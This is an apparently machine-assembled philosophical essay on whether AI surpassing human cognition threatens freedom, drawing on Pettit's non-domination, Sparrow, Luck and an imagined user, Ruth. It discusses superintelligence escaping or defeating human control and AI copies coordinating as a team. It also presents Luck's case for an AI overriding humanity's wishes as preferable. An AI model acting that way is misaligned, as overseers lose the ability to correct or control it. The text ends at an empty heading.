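# Whether AI That Surpasses Most Human Cognitive Abilities Threatens Individual Independence and Freedom

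## What the question asks and what freedom means in it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do better than most people at many tasks that take thought, from proving theorems to diagnosing disease. Philosophers and researchers disagree about how this affects the independence of people who use these systems or live under their decisions. Some hold that such systems endanger personal freedom even when they work well and their owners mean well. Others answer that capability alone threatens nobody, that the danger comes from companies and governments, or that safeguards can contain it. Both sides draw on an old argument in political philosophy about what freedom is, and on recent experiments, usage records and surveys.

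People often treat two questions as one. The first is what would happen if AI far surpassed everyone at nearly everything, and the second is what is happening to people who use today's systems. Someone can consistently believe that a vastly superior AI would end human self-rule and that current chatbots are harmless, or the reverse.

### The argument

In general form the worry runs like this:

1. AI comes to exceed most people at most cognitive tasks.
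2. This gives AI systems, or whoever runs them, power over people. It gives people reason for deference, which means adopting another's judgement because one takes it to be better than one's own. And it makes people replaceable.
3. Power, deference and replaceability each weaken a condition of freedom.
4. So there is a moral risk, even if nobody involved means any harm.

The conclusion is fairly modest, since it is about a risk and not a certainty. But the risk it describes does not depend on bad motives, so a developer cannot answer it by pointing to good intentions.

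Being more capable than people does not by itself give a system power over them. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than nearly everyone, but it has no such power. Superior skill becomes power when it affects choices people care about, when somebody can direct it, and when it is hard to do without. People defer to a system only if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is better than they are. They become replaceable only when an employer or a government that used to need them no longer does. Whether these conditions hold depends on institutions as much as on machines, so a critic can accept every claim about AI's capabilities and still deny that the conditions are met.

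Suppose Ruth has an AI adviser that is better than she is at choosing jobs, treatments and investments. Nobody makes her follow its advice, but she usually regrets overruling it, so over the years she overrules it less and less. The company that runs the adviser can change it overnight without telling her, though so far nothing has gone wrong. Is Ruth less free than before?

### How capable AI has to be, and how capable it is

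AI "surpassing" people can mean three very different things. AI may beat most people at some tasks, as software has done for decades. It may beat most people at most cognitive tasks, which is the premise of the argument. Or it may be a superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

The difference matters for Ruth because, as long as AI surpasses only most people, some human expert is still as good. She can ask a surgeon about an operation the adviser recommends, and a regulator can hire specialists to inspect the adviser. Nobody could check a superintelligence's advice on its merits unaided, so people would have to judge it by its results or rely on other machines. The company holds the power today, but a superintelligence might hold power in its own right.

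As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are somewhere between outperforming most people at some tasks and outperforming them at most tasks. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that he found it working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. Hardly anyone will read the whole proof, but mathematicians can trust the result because experts vetted the statement of the theorem and several independently written checking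 programs accepted the proof. They are still deferring, but with unusually strong evidence, and Ruth has nothing like that evidence when she chooses a career.

A medical case is closer to hers. In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a diagnostic system in which several simulated doctors propose, debate and test diagnoses. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and internet search and 22% without them, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. However, the physicians were generalists, and specialists or whole teams would handle such cases in a real hospital, so the gap shows that the system beat most doctors at a task few of them do alone.

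Leading AI systems are unreliable in ways that affect their advice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) calls their performance "jagged" because they may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. They can also introduce subtle errors into what they write, partly through hallucination (stating invented things as fact). And they often tell users what fits their stated preferences instead of what is accurate. Even if an AI adviser is right more often than Ruth, she can still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

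### What the concepts imply for Ruth

The simplest view is freedom as non-interference, on which a person is free so far as nobody actually obstructs their choices. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this "negative" liberty in a 1958 essay. *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a driver who turns left and then right through empty streets. The driver is free in this negative sense because no one blocks the way, even if a craving for cigarettes determines the route. Ruth is also free in this sense, because nobody stops her from taking the job that the adviser ranks last. Defenders of this view ask what a person could do without hindrance, whatever the person desires, so it makes no difference that she no longer wants to overrule the adviser.

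Freedom as non-domination leads to a different answer. On this view, which philosophers call republican and associate above all with Philip Pettit, a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with their choices, even if that power is never used. The standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a slave whose kindly master doesn't interfere with him. It still seems absurd to call the slave free.

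Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's test to the algorithms behind advertising and social media. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other could make. Ruth's adviser can be put through the same test:

- **Capacity.** The company could drop a vacancy from her list. Pettit's image of domination is a doorkeeper who can "close a door—or jam it, or conceal it", and a hidden vacancy is a concealed door. An honest error would not count, since Pettit means a more or less intentional worsening of someone's options.
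- **Impunity.** This depends on whether Ruth or anyone else could discover the change and make the company pay for it.
- **Choices.** They cover her work, her health and her money.

If she can neither discover such changes nor challenge them, the company dominates her, however good the advice has been.

Hamilton discusses an argument by the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that software cannot itself dominate people because algorithms have no will. They argue that automated rule might even reduce domination by taking moods and discretion out of decisions, provided there is contestability, the practical ability of those affected to challenge a decision and have it changed. If a bank lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan, for example, customers must be able to contest the outcome, or the program may simply pass on the will of its makers. The argument is harder to apply to a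 superintelligence with aims of its own, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people could not be free under one even if it were benevolent.

Republicans object only to arbitrary power, meaning power to interfere that the people affected cannot control or effectively contest. Power can be predictable and still arbitrary, as when a slave learns to read his master's moods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism distinguishes two accounts of what makes power non-arbitrary. On the procedural account, effective rules known to everyone concerned must reliably constrain it. On the democratic account, the people subject to it must control it, directly or indirectly. Pettit's example of such control is Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and orders him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice. If she asks for the keys without notice, Bob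 may refuse, but he is following her orders, so his power is not arbitrary.

Ruth could make the same arrangement by telling her adviser to hold any sale of shares for a day when the market falls. Suppose instead that the company adds the same delay without being asked, because it thinks customers panic. Although her screen would look the same in both cases, the company's delay is paternalism, which means interfering with someone for what the interferer judges to be their own good. Ruth has no control over that delay.

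Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and judgements, so in Ruth's case it concerns her own thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns where the desires behind the action come from. Most accounts of autonomy include both competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, often understood as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse them.

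So it matters what Ruth delegates to the adviser. If she wants a short commute and work with children, and the adviser finds her a job that offers both, she has delegated the search and kept her own values. But if she asks what she ought to want from life and adopts the answer, the authenticity of her values is in doubt.

The case is harder if Ruth thinks carefully, without being manipulated, and decides to follow the adviser in everything. On a procedural account of autonomy, she remains autonomous because she reached the decision in the right way. Other philosophers require "substantive independence" and would say she is not autonomous, because her choices are under another's authority, even though she freely put them there. By that standard, a monk under a vow of obedience is not autonomous either, and critics object that the theory then reserves autonomy for lives its proponents approve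 of. A problem for the procedural account is that years of advice may have shaped the values by which Ruth approves of the adviser, which would make her approval weaker evidence that she is autonomous.

Whichever account is right, Ruth probably keeps what philosophers call basic autonomy, the minimal standing of a responsible adult who can speak for herself. That standing protects adults from unchecked paternalism. But she may fall further short of ideal autonomy, a life as free as possible from influences that distort the self.

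Agency is the capacity to form aims, act on them and affect what happens. Bengio and colleagues treat it as one component of autonomy, but Ruth's case shows why it helps to distinguish the two. Her agency has probably grown, since her treatments work, her savings last and she achieves more of what she sets out to do. But this gain depends on the adviser remaining available if years of relying on it have led to deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never gaining it, because a machine does the task instead. If the service then closes, she can do less than she could before she subscribed. Cognitive offloading, which means handing a particular mental task to a tool while keeping charge of the result, need not lead to deskilling.

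That leaves security, the justified assurance that no one will interfere at will with one's person, livelihood or choices. The 2003 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes its opposite as the condition in which "your welfare depends on the decision of others and you have no come-back". Ruth is secure in this sense only if she has good grounds to expect that the company will not cut her off or favour an employer that pays it, even if her investments are safer than ever against a falling market. An enforceable contract or a rival service she could easily move to would give her such grounds. A long record of honesty would also give her some assurance, although it would not reduce the company's power.

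Some philosophers think this last point exposes a weakness in the republican view. They argue that people under arbitrary power are less free only because interference is more likely, so non-domination is just secure non-interference. Pettit replies that a reliably benevolent master is still a master. But republicans have had trouble saying exactly what must be ruled out for people to be free. If the mere possibility of interference destroyed freedom, no one could freely walk down a street, since a stranger might always attack.

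Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett recently proposed disregarding the possibility that someone is the interfering type when common knowledge that they are not would change nothing of practical importance. If proof that Ruth's company is honest would attract many more customers, then by this test dishonesty is a real possibility in that market and the company dominates her. Critics reply that the proposal amounts to disregarding interference because it is improbable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberty leaves the matter open.

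If the critics are right, a very low measured rate of abuse by AI companies would be strong evidence that people like Ruth are free. On Pettit's view, even a rate of zero would not be enough, because we would still need to know who could abuse the companies' power and who could stop them.

### Why a risk to freedom is not a risk to welfare

Ruth is healthier and richer with the adviser than without it. Whether she is freer is a separate question, as the literature on slavery and empire shows. The slaves of a mild master are better off than those of a cruel one, but republican theorists deny that they are any freer. Conversely, a colony that wins independence from a neglectful empire may get a government that interferes more, but few people would say that it had lost its liberty.

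Defenders of non-interference have their own reason for separating freedom from contentment. If being free meant being able to satisfy one's desires, a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave. Ruth's investment returns and her satisfaction with her adviser are therefore weak evidence about her freedom.

Republican freedom is one good among several, so it need not always take priority. Ruth might sensibly accept a good deal of dependence for a treatment that saves her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of parents and children suggests a better way to think about such trade-offs. Family life is valuable even though parents hold considerable arbitrary power over their children, and children's rights improved it by reducing that power without abolishing the family. Similarly, one can ask whether Ruth could get the good advice while depending less on the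 company.

### What evidence can test

No single method reaches every premise of the argument, and some of the dispute is not empirical at all.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and contests with experts | Whether AI exceeds most people, and at which tasks | Whether anyone gains power from it |
| Controlled experiments | Whether people defer to AI, and what this does to their reasoning and skill in the short run | Whether the effects last outside the laboratory |
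| Records of real use | How often people hand over judgement in ordinary life | What the same people would have done without AI |
| Surveys | What experts expect, and what users notice and fear | Whether they are right |
| Cases where machines already outperform people or decide about them | Whether those affected can contest decisions, and whether institutions still need them | How far the lessons carry over to more capable systems |
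| Philosophical argument | Whether power, deference and replaceability really weaken freedom | How often any of them occurs |

Researchers also look for situational disempowerment in records of AI use. A person is disempowered in this sense if they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values.

The premise about freedom is the hardest to test. Bengio and colleagues found no agreed definition of autonomy in interactions between people and AI, little outside access to data on real conversations, and few studies long enough to distinguish temporary adjustments from lasting changes. They call the possible effects on whole societies highly speculative. Superintelligence has no users to study, so the case must rest on argument and on analogies with familiar kinds of power.

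## Whether people can be free under a well-meaning superior AI

A famous analogy compares life under a superintelligence to life as a pet. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, warned that people might never win back control once computers had it. With luck, he said, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Researchers who take this prospect seriously have mostly worked on what they call the Friendly AI problem of making sure that a superintelligence cares about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would still be unfree if this problem were solved, because they would be in the position of pets even if their owner were kind.

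### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow starts from the 1997 version of Pettit's test of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices open to the other. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can interfere or not as it likes and nothing forces that choice to follow the interests of the people affected, as they judge them. A tax that parliament must defend in public and that voters can overturn is not arbitrary in this sense, so republicans can accept taxes and laws like this without counting them as a loss of freedom.

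A superintelligence could presumably interfere with almost any human choice, so the argument depends on whether its friendliness would stop its power from being arbitrary. Sparrow considers three reasons to think it would.

One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was good for people. Sparrow answers that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator. For Pettit, freedom depends on whether people could contest the decision. Suppose a superintelligent adviser quietly prevents Ruth from making a ruinous investment. The adviser may be right about the investment, but Ruth could not have stopped the adviser if it had been wrong.

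Sparrow thinks that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and something must stop it if they remain unconvinced. The ultimate check is that citizens can overthrow it. A superintelligence might ask people what they want and carry out their wishes, like a civil service that leaves the decisions to parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, since people often do use AI as a tool for their own goals. But even if a superintelligence were superb at listening and explaining, writers on the subject generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, it would consult people only for as long as it chose to.

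Sparrow's argument depends on this assumption about power. The same assumption leads researchers to worry about whether AI will be friendly, since nobody needs the goodwill of a machine they can switch off. Someone who thinks people could keep control of a superintelligence can reject Sparrow's conclusion, but that view also removes much of the Friendly AI problem.

### Would not and could not

The remaining possibility, which some researchers hope to achieve, is an AI that wants to serve humanity and is guaranteed never to want to change that desire. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. Still, he thinks a guarantee that the AI *would not* harm people is too weak, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. To preserve freedom, the AI would have to be one that *could not* act against human interests, presumably because its design made it impossible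 for it ever to want to.

A human master who chooses not to interfere with people is clearly different from one who is prevented from interfering, because the first could change his mind. The distinction is less clear for an AI. Its motives are part of its design, so "it will never want to interfere" and "it cannot want to interfere" might describe the same program.

Pettit's treatment of human motives suggests a way to judge whether a well-meaning AI would have power over people in the republican sense. Simpson (2017) explains in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit doesn't count a moral conviction as a check on power, because someone who believes that interfering is wrong may still do it out of weakness or malice. Pettit does count an inner obstacle that disables the person, such as a phobia. If further training or reflection could change an AI's goals, its goodwill is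 like a conviction, and people remain under its power. If its goals are fixed, its goodwill is more like a phobia, and it is harder to see why a republican should call the AI a master.

Sparrow suspects that an AI with fixed goals might not be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. He also doubts that people could fix a superintelligence's goals, and he warns that a machine with a fixed idea of human interests may come to disagree with people about what those interests are. This last doubt seems the most serious. An AI might be unable to act against Ruth's interests *as its designers had defined them*, while she had no way to correct the definition. Its power would then still be arbitrary, because Pettit's standard is people's interests as they themselves judge them.

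Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", by which free citizens, rich or poor, can look one another in the eye because none of them has to grovel. Sparrow expects that people living under a superintelligence would pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please their owners, and would find it hard to plan while worrying about how it might respond.

This prediction is weaker than the rest of his case. Dogs beg because begging works, but nobody would have a reason to flatter an AI that was reliably devoted to human welfare. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) explains that the eyeball test concerns whether someone has *reason* for fear or deference because another can interfere, not how they feel, and that it applies only once it is clear that the other can interfere. The paper compares the test to checking that a child's spots have gone, which is a sign of recovery from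 measles only if the child had measles. The test therefore can't prove that a superintelligence would dominate people, only show whether they had enough protection against a power already known to exist.

Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence is a genuine prospect, though he says he struggles to form an opinion on whether it is. He concludes that if a machine could interfere in people's choices at will and nobody could check it, its goodwill would not make them free in the republican sense. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, concludes the same about a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor whose decisions citizens cannot effectively contest. But analysing the concept of freedom cannot show that anyone will build such a machine, or that engineers will fail to keep it under control. Sparrow's advice to reconsider researching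 AI at all also depends on how much freedom is worth, and he allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets.

### Luck's reply

That last concession is where Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, attacks. Luck reconstructs Sparrow's argument roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.
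4. Therefore, they should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

Luck compares developing AI to boarding a plane. Passengers accept a small risk of a crash because the best outcome is a safe arrival. But if the best outcome were a traumatic hijacking that everyone survived, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds. Similarly, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad, people could decide against building one without estimating how likely the other outcomes are, provided that not building one wouldn't be worse.

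To test the third premise, Luck puts God in the place of the AI. This God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes, and need not belong to any particular religion. Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply to this God too. Even if God interfered only for people's good and consulted them first, they could not overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore apparently hope that God doesn't exist, so a person who would welcome God must reject one of the premises.

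Luck finds no relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence. Luck also weakens one of Sparrow's doubts about fixed goals. A perfectly good God cannot have immoral desires, and a decent person cannot want to torture a child for fun, but people don't usually conclude that either lacks agency. An AI that could not want to harm people might therefore be an agent too.

A committed defender of the republican view of freedom could accept that even a good God would make people unfree, and hope that there is no God. But the two cases may differ in how sure anyone can be that the master is good. God is good by definition here, while people would have to engineer an AI's goodness and might wrongly believe they had succeeded.

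Luck's own solution, argued through two imagined futures, is to revise the first premise. In both futures, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, grows decadent on the technology it provides and starts to fear the rest of the galaxy. People then decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or may soon have one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

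Luck concludes from this that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when interference was right. Such a dominator would weigh the loss of freedom each time. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

Luck draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus's work on parents to argue that domination is sometimes permissible. Gheaus argues that adults could not raise children without some power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, because removing that power would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. Gheaus concludes that parents should dominate children as little as possible while still providing both. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children.

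Luck therefore grants Sparrow's central claim that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them less free. They disagree about whether people should want to be free of *all* domination.

The two futures show that freedom can be outweighed, but they don't justify giving an AI much power over ordinary life. In the better future, the AI prevents an atrocity against others, and republicans already accept that a state may restrain people who would dominate their neighbours. It doesn't follow that an AI may choose Ruth's career. Luck also stipulates that the AI's judgement is correct. Real people would have to find out whether it is, and Luck is not particularly confident that an actual superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

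Parents' power over a child normally ends when the child grows up, and a court can remove it earlier if they abuse it. Nobody could take power away from an AI that defeats every attempt to limit it.

### Whether anyone is free from domination

Sparrow and Luck both rely on Pettit's theory. Some critics think the theory implies that nobody has ever been free. If they are right, a superintelligence could not take republican freedom away, because nobody would have it in the first place.

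Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. If one master is eager to attack and the other two are kind, the slave is plainly at the mercy of the kind ones. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree if all three are kind, because he does what he wants only with their joint permission and still has reason to keep their favor.

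Simpson's more realistic case is a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so one attacker couldn't beat him, but two could. All the villagers have sincerely rejected the caste system, but only their convictions protect him, and Pettit doesn't count convictions as a check on power. Everyone lives among groups that could overpower them by acting together, so Simpson concludes that Pettit's theory makes everyone unfree, including kings and generals.

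Pettit can't easily reply that unorganised groups have no real power, because his own theory depends on that power. In his republic, citizens keep the state in check partly through their ability to rise up together, even when they have not yet organised. Simpson argues that if this ability is real, so is their ability to gang up on any one citizen. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) discusses a related objection from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. If everyone else willed to encroach on you, Kolodny asks, wouldn't they succeed?

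Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her successfully. But even two who wanted to could not do it together until each knew of the other's wish and they shared some plan, such as where to meet. In a healthy society, even raising the subject is risky. So the neighbours are only a *potential* team. They would be a *capable* team, and would dominate her, if they lacked only the wish to attack.

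The white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century could often act as a team. A Black man who entered might know, as they all did, that if one of them told him to leave, the others would back the demand, so he was under their power even if nobody said anything.

Lovett and Pettit can then explain how citizens can control the state without dominating each other. In a robust democracy, people who protest against a coup can expect others to join them, whereas someone who proposes attacking a random neighbour can expect condemnation. In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes more generally between its being possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you and its being merely possible *that* such an agent will come to exist. He holds that only an existing agent dominates you, and only if it is aware of its power.

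The reply works for joggers, but it raises a difficulty in the case of a slave and three masters. Lovett and Pettit concede that the masters could form a team so easily that the slave has good reason to fear them, but deny that they already dominate him as a team. They attribute his fear to the probability that the masters will soon be able to do so. A slave may therefore have every reason to grovel without being dominated, which is a problem for a theory meant to explain what is wrong with having to grovel.

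None of this helps to defend a superintelligence, which would need no accomplices and would presumably know what it could do. If one existed and nobody could check it, it could interfere with people, so it would dominate them on Pettit's account. But until someone builds one, it is only a possible dominator and makes no one unfree. Groups of weaker AI systems are a less clear case. Copies of one program that exchange messages might learn each other's aims and agree on a plan far more easily than two strangers by a park, and could then be a capable team even if none of them was very powerful alone.

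Suppose instead that Simpson is right that freedom must rest partly on civic virtue, meaning people's restraint towards each other. Then one can't object to a friendly AI merely because people have only its goodwill to protect them, since they also rely partly on their neighbours' goodwill. However, Ruth and her neighbours have power over each other, so each depends on the other's restraint. Simpson quotes Thomas Hobbes's observation that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by joining with others. A superintelligence that could defeat any coalition would not depend on anyone's restraint.

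That suggests the trouble might be inequality and not power as such, which is close to the view in Kolodny's *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025). Kolodny calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of the wish for protection from invasion and the objection to social hierarchy. He thinks people have a claim not to be set beneath others, but that only individual human beings can be anyone's superior or inferior in the relevant sense. Much of what is repellent about being a pet, as in Minsky's analogy, is the low rank, yet on Kolodny's view a machine could not outrank anyone. People could still object to being exposed to its power, or to the rank of the humans who commanded it.

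Pettit replies that Kolodny's approach makes goodwill too powerful a remedy. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if rank were the only problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well disposed towards her. He objects that Torvald would still have every legal power he had before, and Sparrow objects to a friendly superintelligence on the same grounds.

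### Probability instead of power

Other critics hold that freedom depends on how probable interference is. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but lives alone, foraging and meditating. According to Simpson, who is sympathetic to this criticism, Kramer agrees that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that he makes them any less free. A friendly superintelligence would be very similar to the giant.

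The disagreement is easier to see if the risk is split into two factors:

chance of interference = chance that the agent wants to interfere × chance that it succeeds if it wants to

Suppose a superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of turning against Ruth, and would certainly succeed if it did. Suppose also that a local gang has a one-in-a-hundred chance of wanting to rob her, but the police are so good that only one in ten thousand attempts would succeed. The overall chance of harm is one in a million in both cases. If probability is all that matters, the superintelligence and the gang reduce her freedom equally. A republican will say that only the superintelligence dominates her.

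Republican theorists apply probability to whether an AI would interfere if it were inclined to. Lovett and Pettit describe protection as raising the probability that an agent won't interfere *however it is inclined*. A working off switch or a rival system able to resist raises that probability, whereas research that makes AI friendlier reduces the chance that it will be inclined to interfere.

Other positions fall in between. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde 2024) offers a republican account on which people are unfree if they face a *risk* of arbitrary interference. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) keeps the liberal idea of freedom but argues that a benevolent master lowers the quality of freedom, not its quantity. On that account, Ruth might have as many options under a friendly superintelligence as she has now, but her freedom to choose among them would be worth less.

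The probability view is the most favourable to a friendly superintelligence, but it depends on how likely the system is to turn on people, which nobody knows. The giant's neighbours can watch him for years, but the good behaviour of weaker AI systems would be poor evidence about a system that no one could restrain, and a mistake might be impossible to correct. Small risks also add up. If the chance that the system turned on people were one in a thousand each year, independently of other years, the chance that it did so within a century would be nearly 10%. Someone who cares only about probability therefore still has good reason to want checks that work even if the system's goodwill fails.

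### The machine or its owner

In Sparrow's scenario the machine is the master, but with today's systems the company is the more obvious candidate, as it was in Ruth's case.

Whether a machine can dominate anyone depends on what it takes to be an agent. In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts something as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. The agent need not be very flexible. Pettit says that lifeguards who only follow set plans for a few kinds of emergency could dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim. He is writing about people and groups, but his definition doesn't require a living body, so it seems to cover an AI system that pursues goals.

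His requirement that a dominator be aware of its power is harder for software to meet. If a spam filter deletes a job offer sent to Ruth, it affects her life without being aware that it can. So the filter doesn't dominate her, but a company that knowingly controls it might.

This fits the argument by Sparks and Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no will. It is also compatible with machines making people freer. Simpson points out that when people protect us, we depend on their will, and suggests in passing that machines might one day protect us without intending to. For example, a bank's computer could enforce a limit on withdrawals that nobody could override. But if somebody could reprogram the computer, its users would depend on that person.

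Hamilton is less careful about the distinction, and attributes domination both to algorithms and to the executives behind them. He gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements on other devices might spoil the surprise, and compares him to a slave who flatters his master. But an advertisement that happened to reveal the ring would be an accident, and accidents are not domination under Pettit's test.

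His political examples are stronger, because in each of them somebody made a decision. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk complied with the Turkish leadership's demand to censor some content on his platform X. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI ended the bid by blocking his access. That may well have been reasonable, but it meant a private company took an option away from voters.

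Hamilton also explains why people can't escape by closing their accounts. Avoiding Google's data collection, for example, would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, and anyone who did so would still be governed by politicians whom other users had elected. He argues that people need "antipower", enough power of their own to hold these companies to account. He admits that recent research dispels some fears about the effects of social media algorithms, but maintains that unaccountable power makes people unfree even if it does little harm. His cases are therefore evidence about who holds power over users rather than how badly they have used it.

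*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives a similar answer for chatbots. If a model refuses a request about gendered wording in an email because of the values its developer gave it, the developer is imposing those values on the user. Such constraints can in principle be coercive, and the primary coercer would then be whoever set them, not the AI. Whether they are coercive in practice depends on background conditions, presumably including how easily the user could switch to another model.

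This is a problem for Sparrow's suggestion that people would be free alongside an AI that *could not* act against humanity's interests. Humanity cannot give orders as a single agent, so in practice someone would have to decide what its interests were. If a company made a superintelligence perfectly obedient to itself, the machine would no longer dominate anyone, but the company would control its extraordinary abilities and Ruth would depend on the company more than before. If the machine escaped the company's control, it would dominate the company's executives along with everybody else. Ruth would be free in the republican sense only if people controlled the machine and the public effectively controlled those people.

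There may also be nobody in charge. Many firms might use many simple systems that together leave Ruth with little control over her life, though no single system is decisive. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke uses the term "systemic domination" for cases in which social norms and practices disempower people although no particular person does. Kolodny thinks this strains the word, because it is hard to make sense of domination without some person, group or thing that dominates.

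Pettit's 2026 paper offers a way to take such cases seriously even when no one is to blame. He gives the example of a new technology that makes people's hard-earned skills redundant. Even if nobody has wronged them, they can complain to the state, because it is able to put things right. He argues that the state should provide them with resources, partly so that others cannot exploit their need by drawing them into contracts that would leave them dominated.

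## Whether better judgement entitles AI to be followed

The republican objection to a superior AI is about its power, so it applies however good the AI's judgement is. But good judgement is the main reason anyone would want to follow an AI. It can seem irrational for Ruth to make up her own mind if her adviser knows better than she does, or for a country to hold elections if an AI knows better than parliament. The argument about Ruth's beliefs is much stronger than the argument about who should rule, and accepting one doesn't commit anyone to the other.

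### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers call someone an epistemic authority for Ruth if that person is much better placed than she is to know about some subject. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes a dispute about how she should treat such a person's opinion. Linda Zagzebski defends *preemption*, the view that the authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" instead of being added to them. On this view, if a heart specialist tells Ruth that her chest pain is harmless, she should believe it because the specialist does. She needn't forget her own hunches, but they should no longer support or weaken her belief. On the *total evidence* view, Ruth should give the specialist's opinion great weight but consider it together with everything else she knows.

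The main argument for preemption, which goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on track records. If the specialist is right more often than Ruth, she generally replaces a more reliable opinion with a less reliable one when she overrules the specialist. Her error rate will match the specialist's only if she follows the specialist every time.

Critics reply that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot worked out that he should fly part of a long route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and set off in his own plane without explaining why. Bocheński followed him. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may never have considered his pupil's reasons, which may have been good.

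Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this dispute to AI. He thinks some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities if authority requires reliability rather than beliefs. He grants that preemption is especially tempting with AI, since a narrow system doesn't get tired and may have an excellent record, but argues that AI makes the familiar problems with preemption worse. Users may assume that the system has already taken their own reasons into account. A system that selects what people read can shape the standards by which they judge it, and it doesn't show the hesitation that might reveal a human expert's doubts. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no grounds for her conclusion.

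Lange therefore defends a total evidence view, which he turns into a rule. A user should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the area in which it has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. Ruth's adviser, for example, might recommend a job in another city without knowing that her mother is ill.

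That last clause brings Lange's view closer to preemption than his definition suggests. When none of the exceptions applies, Ruth's own opinion makes no difference to what she believes. The exceptions help her only to the extent that she can recognise when they apply. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the adviser improves her record only if the adviser is wrong in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Choosing cases that well is difficult if the adviser errs one time in ten, and harder if it errs one time in a hundred.

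Lange claims that his view keeps experts in practice, explains why people can be right to distrust AI, and supports human oversight without relying on moral values. The claim about oversight seems least convincing. If humans are in charge to catch the machine's mistakes, the case for oversight gets weaker as mistakes become rarer and harder to notice. Lange's argument is better suited to current systems, few of which he thinks meet his standard for authority.

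### What accuracy alone implies

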